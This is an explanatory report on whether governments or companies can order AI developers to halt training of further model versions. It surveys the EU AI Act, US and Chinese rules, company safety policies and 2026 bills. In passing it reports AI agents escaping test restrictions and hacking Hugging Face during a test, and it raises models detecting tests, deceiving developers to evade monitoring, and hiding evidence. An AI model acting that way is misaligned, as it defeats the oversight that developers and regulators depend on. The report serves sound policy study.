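# Ordering a Developer to Stop Work on Further Versions of an AI Model: Justification and Waste

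## What a halt on further versions stops

A development halt is an order or decision that stops an AI company from training a model or working on its successors. A deployment halt only keeps the model from customers, whether or not they already had it, and the company's engineers may continue working on it and its successors. Both became practical matters in 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable Claude models. In July, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In August OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks.

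Ordering a developer to stop work on the next version of a model goes further than taking a model off the market. People disagree about whether a government could justify such an order or would only waste engineering and testing that the developer has already done. Much of the disagreement depends on which stage of the work stops and for which version, since the word "halt" specifies neither.

### The life of a model

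Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, is building a model called Larch 1. Before the large pre-training run, Tarn's staff collect data, test ideas in small runs and reserve computing power. During pre-training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Engineers call the result a base model. It has broad knowledge, but it does not reliably follow instructions, and it will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one.

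Post-training turns the base model into a product Tarn could sell. Engineers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. This stage produces most refusals of dangerous requests and much of a modern model's skill at long tasks, so it can make a model safer and more capable at once.

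Tarn's evaluators measure how well Larch 1 can hack computers or assist with biology, and they try to break its safeguards. This testing overlaps with training, since evaluators don't need a finished model. In its 2024 safety report on the o1 models, OpenAI described outside testers working with snapshots from different stages of training.

Before Tarn releases Larch 1 to customers, its staff may start using the model internally to write code and run experiments, including experiments for the next model. After release, Tarn patches faults, adds classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), and some months later sells Larch 1.5, which is the same base model with more post-training. By then another team is pre-training Larch 2. On a given day Tarn might be selling Larch 1, testing Larch 1.5, and training Larch 2 using some code written by Larch 1.5.

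### From restricted access to deletion

A regulator or Tarn's own board could step in at several of these points. The orders below run from least to most drastic.

| Order | What stops | What may go on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Some customers' use of Larch 1, or some kinds of use | Everyone else's use, and all work inside Tarn |
| Withdraw from the market | All outside use of Larch 1 | Internal use, and work on Larch 1.5 and Larch 2 |
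| Stop internal use | Use of Larch 1 by Tarn's staff and automated agents | Training of later versions, without Larch 1's help |
| Stop training of further versions | Work on Larch 1.5, Larch 2 or both | Sale of Larch 1, unless another order covers it |
| Delete the model | Any use of Larch 1, by anyone, for good | A fresh start |

Restriction and withdrawal are deployment halts. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the restriction, withdrawal or recall of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In practice, a restriction can lead to a withdrawal. The June 2026 directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez describes, it withdrew both models for everyone.

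Internal use is easy to overlook because a rule about releasing a model may not cover it. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the largest models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under that definition, a ban on deploying Larch 1 would leave Tarn free to run thousands of copies in its own research department, although the law does require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use. A developer can stop internal use too. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. The company wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

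An order to stop training halts development rather than deployment. Company policies already make this distinction. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability cannot be released until its safeguards are good enough, while a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, regardless of any plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise lists "continued development and internal use" alongside deployment as activities that may be approved for a model.

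Each order in the table interrupts more than the one above it but does not include the orders above it. Tarn could stop training Larch 2 and keep selling Larch 1. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records a similar commitment from OpenAI, which promises to "halt further development" at critical capability levels but does not address taking models out of use. Perez sorts halting provisions by whether they target a running system, a service, a model's availability on the market, or the decision to develop or deploy. The last class combines two decisions that can be made separately.

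An order to "stop training" leaves open whether testing must stop too, and OpenAI has paused training both with and without testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI explained that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, because those would supply the evidence for going ahead. In September, after an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Stopping testing as well makes sense when the test environment is itself the hazard, but when the hazard is that too little is known about the model, it removes the means of finding out.

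### Three meanings of "further version"

Suppose Tarn receives an order to "cease work on further versions of Larch 1". "Further versions" might include a safety patch, such as a short round of training that closes a known gap in the model's refusals. It might mean Larch 1.5, an upgrade on the same base model. Or it might mean Larch 2, whose base model Tarn is training from scratch, with new weights but much of the old data, code and know-how.

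The order's effect depends on this choice. If patches count as further versions, the order forbids Tarn to repair the fault that prompted it. Perez notes that after the June directive, Anthropic's models returned to full availability once the company had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated way around its safeguards. If the directive had also forbidden all further work, training that classifier would have violated it. If the order covers upgrades but not new base models, Tarn can move its engineers to Larch 2, which would probably be the more capable model. If it covers only new base models, Tarn can use the spare computing power for post-training and get a much stronger Larch 1.5.

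Existing law offers no common default. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life cycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and count everything the same developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. On this reading, the patch and Larch 1.5 are still Larch 1 but Larch 2 is a different model, so a European order about "the model" would cover the patch and Larch 1.5 but not Larch 2. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers merge weights and distil models (train one model on the outputs of another), which makes it hard to say where one model ends.

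California requires developers to publish a report with each "new frontier model, or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Letting developers decide this may work for a duty to publish, but it would be odd in an order to stop work, because Tarn would be deciding what the order forbade.

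Computing power would sort Tarn's projects badly, although it looks like a more objective test. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that this test never applies to the original developer. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers describe institutions that quickly changed what openly available models could do by training them further, with modest data and far less than a third of the compute. Small changes can also undo safeguards. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cites research in which a few adversarial examples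 removed a model's safety training for as little as $200. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the size of a small training run whether it is a patch, an upgrade or sabotage.

A clear order to Tarn would therefore have to specify which work it covers. It might forbid pre-training Larch 2, forbid post-training that raises Larch 1's scores on listed capability tests, and expressly allow repairs. Tarn's engineers would then know immediately which machines to turn off, though the ban on post-training would still cause disputes, because training a model to be more honest about its limits may also make it more useful.

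### Checkpoints and resumption

Turning the machines off does not erase the work, because training software regularly saves checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains a copy of the weights, the training algorithm's internal state and its place in the data. Developers save them mainly because chips fail. A run may use thousands of chips for months, and without checkpoints a failure would send it back to the beginning.

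A developer can also use saved checkpoints to resume after an ordered halt. Say Tarn saves Larch 2 every three hours, and the order arrives on day 60 of a 90-day run. Tarn loses at most three hours of computing. If the order lapses a month later, engineers load the last checkpoint and continue from day 60. If the order instead requires Tarn to delete the model, as regulators have required in some cases about personal data, Tarn has to start the run over.

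After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused research work that could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and restarted those that met the new security rules. OpenAI wrote that meeting those rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A checkpoint preserves the state of a run, but it doesn't put idle chips to use or remove a rival's head start. It also leaves a partly trained Larch 2 on Tarn's servers, where someone could steal it.

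An order can come even earlier. Large runs take planning, and the European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will pass the legal threshold. A regulator could therefore learn of Larch 2 when its developer had only reserved the chips, so an order would not interrupt a run in progress.

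### Who orders the halt, and whom it binds

OpenAI's halts in 2026 were voluntary, and the company chose what to stop and what standard it had to meet to restart. The June directive to Anthropic was mandatory. OpenAI's delay of its GPT-5.6 model that same month fell in between. The company complied with a government request under protest, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has played down the difference, arguing that pacing means developers taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the difference affects how a halt ends, because a company can lift its own halt under market pressure. Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would resist that pressure.

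A halt on Tarn alone also differs from a halt on every developer. *What's in a Pause?* (2023), an essay from an online debate about an AI moratorium, argues that a halt by one company or country does little about the race and gives an advantage to the least responsible competitors. The essay favours an agreement among countries and international companies that would leave current systems in use and let safety research continue, but it grants that nobody at the time could monitor or enforce an immediate pause. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) outlines technical measures that would let governments carry out a coordinated halt on development and deployment. Coordination can also start with developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checks on capability, and Perez notes that the heads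 of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

### The two positions

People who want such orders to cover development say that a model can be dangerous before it is released, or even if it never is. CFG argues that tests may miss abilities that show up only in real use, that a capable enough model might recognise a test and behave differently, and that theft or accidents can spread a model its developer never meant to release. Tests would be even less reliable for models that keep learning in use, because the model would change after it was tested. OpenAI itself wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally at the time. On this view, withdrawing Larch 1 doesn't address the larger problem, which is that Larch 2 may share its faults, will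 probably be more capable, and may be partly built by Larch 1.

People who oppose such orders answer that a deployment halt already keeps a bad model from the public, while a development halt also stops the people who could fix it. They call the order wasteful because Tarn has already paid for two-thirds of a training run and months of evaluation that it could no longer use. Delay also harms everyone else. Even *What's in a Pause?*, which supports an eventual moratorium, concedes that acting too soon does harm and that bans can block work with tremendous benefits. If the order binds only Tarn, less careful rivals gain an advantage. If compliance is hard to check, the halt may amount to what the essay calls a smokescreen, with developers carrying on as before and releasing slightly later.

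## What laws in force and company policies allow to be stopped

Today's AI laws give a regulator little basis for stopping Tarn from training Larch 2. Several let an authority take Larch 1 away from customers. Some clauses do cover development, but nearly all are voluntary, and the developer usually decides whether its own model has met the condition for stopping.

### Seven binding requirements among forty instruments

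Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, searched forty AI governance instruments for provisions on stopping. The forty include statutes, a treaty, technical standards and company policies. He chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that forbid particular outputs, such as deepfakes. He does not claim to cover every country, and he thinks the list is probably incomplete even by his own criteria.

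Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding requirement, meaning that they give an authority the power to order a halt, require a company to carry one out, or require a company to build in the means of halting.

| Instrument | Who acts, and when | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The European Commission, for general-purpose models; national authorities, providers and user organisations, for high-risk systems | Availability of the model; availability or use of the system |
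| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider, within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the system's labelling of AI content | The licensee's use |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | A provider that finds illegal content; regulators, if the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious | The content; the service |
| China, Measures on human-like AI (2026) | A provider facing a major security threat; regulators, after a refusal to correct or in serious cases | The service |
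| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister, after finding a breach of safety duties | The operator's provision of the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers, providers and state agencies, after a serious incident | The running system and its availability |

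Only the European Act has a binding provision for the general-purpose models that products are built on, and that provision concerns their presence on the market. In Perez's survey, every entry that targets the decision to develop a model is voluntary.

The figure "seven of forty" makes binding rules look scarcer than they are, because Tarn counts thirteen very similar American state laws on companion chatbots separately. Another twelve of the forty are standards, voluntary principles, pledges and company policies. Seven is nearly half of the remaining fifteen. The more important finding for Tarn is that none of the seven is aimed at training.

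A list of AI-specific instruments leaves out data-protection and export-control law. Regulators have used data-protection law to stop companies from training on personal data, and the US government used export-control law to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An authority without an AI law may still have another law it can use.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to study how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents and classified each incident under rules he had written beforehand. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

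In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as an interruption. The other 241 incidents involved a stop, most often by a company's own decision (76 cases). Agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and a technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32 cases.

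Perez looked at what would have made a stop possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classed 506 as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technology. One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its racial skew was publicly known, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it.

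Those figures suggest that new legal powers would do more than new off-switches. The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. For these systems, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. Most of the 30 were vehicles and robots rather than language models, so even this reversal is weak evidence about a company like Tarn.

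The machine coding weakens the results further. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez deliberately chose 24 hard cases on which they had agreed, and overruled them in five. More importantly, he had instructed the models to class deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 "legal" cases, so about two-thirds of them depend on a decision he made in advance. He acknowledges that another reader could call many of these gaps technical. The finding that most harmful systems run on without interruption is better supported, since the share is 83% among the incidents that both models coded identically throughout.

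Even with perfect coding, the study could not show whether a development halt works, because its categories cover what interrupted a system already in use. If a developer stops a dangerous model halfway through training, no harm occurs and the case will probably never appear in the database.

### Europe: market powers and a voluntary condition on development

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority power over a frontier developer. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date on which the Commission could begin enforcement, including recalls.

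The same article lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious concern. Reducing a risk usually means doing more work on the model. If the Commission used both powers on Larch 1, Tarn would have to take the model off the market and continue working on it to fix the problem.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. On a plain reading, Tarn could obey an order to withdraw Larch 1 and carry on training Larch 2. But under the Act, providers of the most capable models are also expected to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with pre-training. A developer may therefore have duties during training, although the Act contains no express power to stop training.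 It is unclear how a court would reconcile these duties with the exemption.

The EU's Code of Practice covers development more directly. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has found the "systemic risks" acceptable. These are the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the Measure as a go/no-go decision on development, release and use.

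Perez nevertheless classes Measure 4.2 as a restriction on the market, and the steps it lists show why. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. Stopping a training run is not on the list. Read strictly, though, the measure could require Tarn to freeze the Larch 2 run until a new assessment clears it, because the signatory has to take these steps "prior to proceeding". Tarn's lawyers could answer that the safeguards listed elsewhere in the Code include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, which is itself development. The sensible reading is that Tarn should stop training that raises the risk and continue training that lowers it. The Code does not make that distinction, which is hard to apply for the same reasons that "further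 version" was hard to define.

The signatory also writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether a model meets them. The Code limits this freedom. Levels of risk must be measurable, and the signatory must leave a safety margin for abilities that tests fail to bring out or that appear after testing. Before releasing a model, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes, in general terms, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. The AI Office could therefore learn about plans for Larch 1.5 before the developer builds it.

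The Code's legal force is indirect. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But when the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account what the company committed to under the Code. A developer that broke Measure 4.2 by continuing to train could therefore face a larger fine for some other breach.

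### The United States and China

The US government has explicitly avoided claiming a general power over development. On June 2, 2026, the President signed Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to create classified tests of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary scheme with developers. Under the scheme, a developer could give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause lists development alongside release, so it covers training runs as well as finished products.

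The disclaimer limits only its own section of the order. It left the government's powers under other statutes intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls against Anthropic. The federal government thus disclaims a published procedure for approving models, with criteria a developer could prepare for, but can still act suddenly under laws written for other purposes.

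Later measures have not created a power to stop a model. On September 29, 2026, the President and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends layers of internal controls and outside audits. Perez found nothing in it about halting. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Neither state gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model. Bills in Congress would create such powers, but none has become law.

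The clearest official US advice on stopping AI development is in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST advises that when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Each organisation decides for itself what is unacceptable and when a risk has become manageable, and nobody outside checks those decisions.

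Under China's Interim Measures of 2023, further training can be a remedy. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the fault, for example through "model optimization training" (in an unofficial translation). If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, article 21 lets regulators suspend the service.

Article 14 of China's rules thus prescribes more training for a faulty model while the bad output, and perhaps the whole service, stays off. An order against all further versions would forbid that repair. The comparison has limits because China wrote these rules to control information, and training a model to avoid a forbidden topic adds little to what it can do. The added capability might be a good deal greater when a developer trains a hacking assistant to be safer.

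### What companies have promised

Companies have promised to halt development in circumstances where no legislature yet requires them to. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes their pledge that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model "at all, if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, and some have since changed it.

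According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Anthropic made its promise before Seoul, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without sufficient protection. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten third version, which it called a voluntary framework.

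Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, puts its commitments to delay in an appendix on competitors. The appendix sets out three scenarios, and according to Perez, Anthropic commits in two of them to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Under the old promise, a halt depended on the model and its safeguards. Now it also depends on Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic decides how much delay is needed. The change addresses the objection that a developer that stops alone helps careless rivals. But it also makes it much harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to its promise, because the company can cite its rivals as well as its own tests to justify not stopping.

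In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI still promises to halt development at the "Critical" level. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which is easier than showing that they work. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group. The second version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

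The clause was nearly tested in August 2026, when OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Perez recounts that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved Astra into isolated test environments, but continued development. That may well have been a reasonable response to an uncertain result, but it also shows how much depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold.

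The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Perez examined, has no comparable halt on development. If the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable, the company withholds the model from outside deployment. DeepMind had promised more in its first framework, in May 2024. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other protective measures instead.

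### How much the promises bind

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve of these policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under its standard for a pause clause, a company should name a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and the level of protection it must have once a model shows that sign. The company should also commit in advance to pausing development or deployment if it cannot provide that protection, and to resuming only when it can.

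Across the standard's 65 weighted criteria, the companies' overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The study found that most companies qualified their commitments to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. This also weakens the commitments to pause, because if a company never defines an intolerable risk, no one can show that it ignored one.

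The scores measure whether companies made commitments in writing. The study did not grade the quality of those commitments or check whether companies kept them, so a firm with a vague policy might be readier to stop than one with a precise policy. The scoring also involved judgement, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned the top score. Before that happened, the study had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification and that several had begun to measure risk relative to competitors. If each company may relax its standards because another has, they can all end up with lower standards that no one has decided are safe.

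California's SB 53 gives the written promises some force. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The state could therefore penalise a company for breaking its own promise to halt, even though the law gives the state no power to order the halt. This may perversely discourage firm promises, because a company that writes "we will stop training at this score" takes on a legal risk that it avoids by writing "we may consider pausing".

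Perez calls the underlying problem a self-judging trigger, because the company that would lose out by stopping also decides whether the evidence requires it. Better tests would help only if someone else could inspect them. Anthropic's own policy anticipates a version of this problem in which AI systems, once they automate research and development, may also produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be good at hiding evidence. The policy recommends that such analyses meet very high standards of evidence. Perez considers this a poor answer, and he is right that stricter standards do little if the system under suspicion prepares the evidence.

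### The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023

Researchers had worked through many of these problems before the current policies took shape. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a GovAI paper, proposed a scheme in which a dangerous result at one company would stop related work at all of them. It had five steps:

1. Developers or outside specialists test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
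2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses further training and fine-tuning of that model. It also pauses the development and deployment of similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and holds back related research from publication.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
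5. Developers resume once they meet set safety thresholds.

Unlike a general moratorium, the proposed pause would require a model to fail a specific test, and it could happen again each time a model failed. Alaga and Schuett wanted a high threshold because they regarded pausing as very intrusive, but not one so high that it would miss a truly dangerous model. They did not specify the threshold or define a "similar" model, which could mean one with a similar design, size, training data or amount of computing power. If Larch 2 failed, a broad definition might require every large developer to stop, while a narrow one might let a competitor continue with a nearly identical model.

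Step two of the scheme also stops fine-tuning, while step four may require it to make the model safer, so in practice the pause would need an exception for safety work. On waste, the paper repeated advice from earlier research that developers should plan for possible pauses, have other projects ready for the idle chips, and avoid promising release dates. A company that did this would lose less in a halt, though it would still lose time on the model itself.

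The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers of highly general AI should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The statement was easy to agree with because it didn't define "sufficiently".

Alaga and Schuett outlined four ways to run the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any client's model failed. A law could also require them to test and to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw antitrust law as a major obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking it. That concern might ease if an independent auditor passed on the warning. With a legal duty to pause, competitors would not need to negotiate an agreement, but none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contains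 such a duty.

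## Bills that would reach development, and the reasons given for them

By December 2026, members of Congress and California legislators had proposed several powers that no AI law yet gives a regulator, including orders to suspend training and caps on research computing. Most of the federal bills would mainly regulate a model's release. The proposals that go beyond release came after a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, but California had tried to regulate training two years earlier.

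### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The copy of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws, titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also covers large fine-tuning projects that cost more than $10 million. An expensive upgrade such as Larch 1.5 might therefore have counted as a covered model in its own right, while a cheap safety patch would not.

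Before training a covered model, Tarn would have had to secure it against theft and tampering and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe how Tarn would test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Tarn would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version under Tarn's control.

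SB 1047 set conditions for starting a training run and required Tarn to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but it left Tarn to write down the conditions for one. The attorney general could, however, have sued for an injunction if Tarn broke the law. If Larch 2 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, Tarn could not have released it or used it internally for anything except training and evaluation, so training could have continued even then.

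An analysis for the California State Assembly called the amended bill a strong framework but warned that some issues needed refinement before implementation. Opponents thought the shutdown duty would do harm even if it never led to a shutdown. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might have to switch it off.

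Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

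The objection about small models was good. The California Legislature's bill would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, but the $100 million floor would have stayed. The objection about settings is weaker for development. A model in training has no customers and so no setting, but someone could still steal it, or it could escape from a test.

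The governor had taken one side of a dilemma over whether to act before the evidence is strong. In 2025, when legislators were considering the narrower SB 53, the California State Assembly's analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jumped.

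### What the 2026 proposals would stop

| Proposal | Who decides, and when | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | A new federal regulator, before a model's release | Release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | The federal government, if a model is dangerous | Release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Release |
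| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Lieu and Moran) | The Department of Homeland Security, in emergencies such as loss of control | The model's operation, wholly or partly |
| California AB 1 (Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan) | The state's emergency services office, by emergency order | Training, use or release |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The Commerce Secretary, if a model is too dangerous; a federal AI centre, by standing rules | Release; in an emergency, the model; growth in capabilities beyond a set rate |
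| California SB 27 (Senator Becker) | The statute itself from April 2027; later the emergency services office, after formal findings | Part of a developer's research computing; research use of its newest models |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*. They found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would set up a licensing scheme, so Tarn could not release Larch 2 until the regulator approved it. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

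These two bills would slow work on further versions only indirectly. If the regulator refused to approve Larch 2, Tarn would lose income that could have paid for the next version.

### Going to court before or after a block

The release bills differ most in what the government must prove and when. A draft that Senate leaders were negotiating in September would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a developer could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under Anthropic's draft, which *Politico* published in October, the Commerce Department would have to petition a court before blocking a release and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would give no deference to the department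 or to outside evaluators.

A slow court hurts whichever side has to sue. If Tarn has to sue, Larch 2 may stay off the market while the judges deliberate, even if the government was wrong. If the government has to sue, customers may be using Larch 2 in the meantime, even if the government was right.

Anthropic's draft would also require the court to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He has a point, because a judge needs to compare the two harms to decide whether a block is justified. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the draft's wording on state laws "not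 precise enough" and promised a revision.

Some judicial control is defensible. The June directive against Anthropic had shown how suddenly the executive branch could act, and Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious" government. A court could allow an emergency order for a few days and then require evidence. This would address much of that concern without leaving a dangerous model in use throughout a lawsuit.

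### Emergency orders

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a way to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies, order a company to shut down or otherwise limit its model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, so defying an order for a year could cost Tarn $7.3 billion.

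The bill leaves much of its scope to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents it covers. Those rules would determine whether an order could apply to a model still in training. Shutting down a running model would stop an escaped agent but would not, by itself, stop Tarn from training a successor. Moran appears to want the bill to allow such development. When he co-sponsored it, he said, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should."

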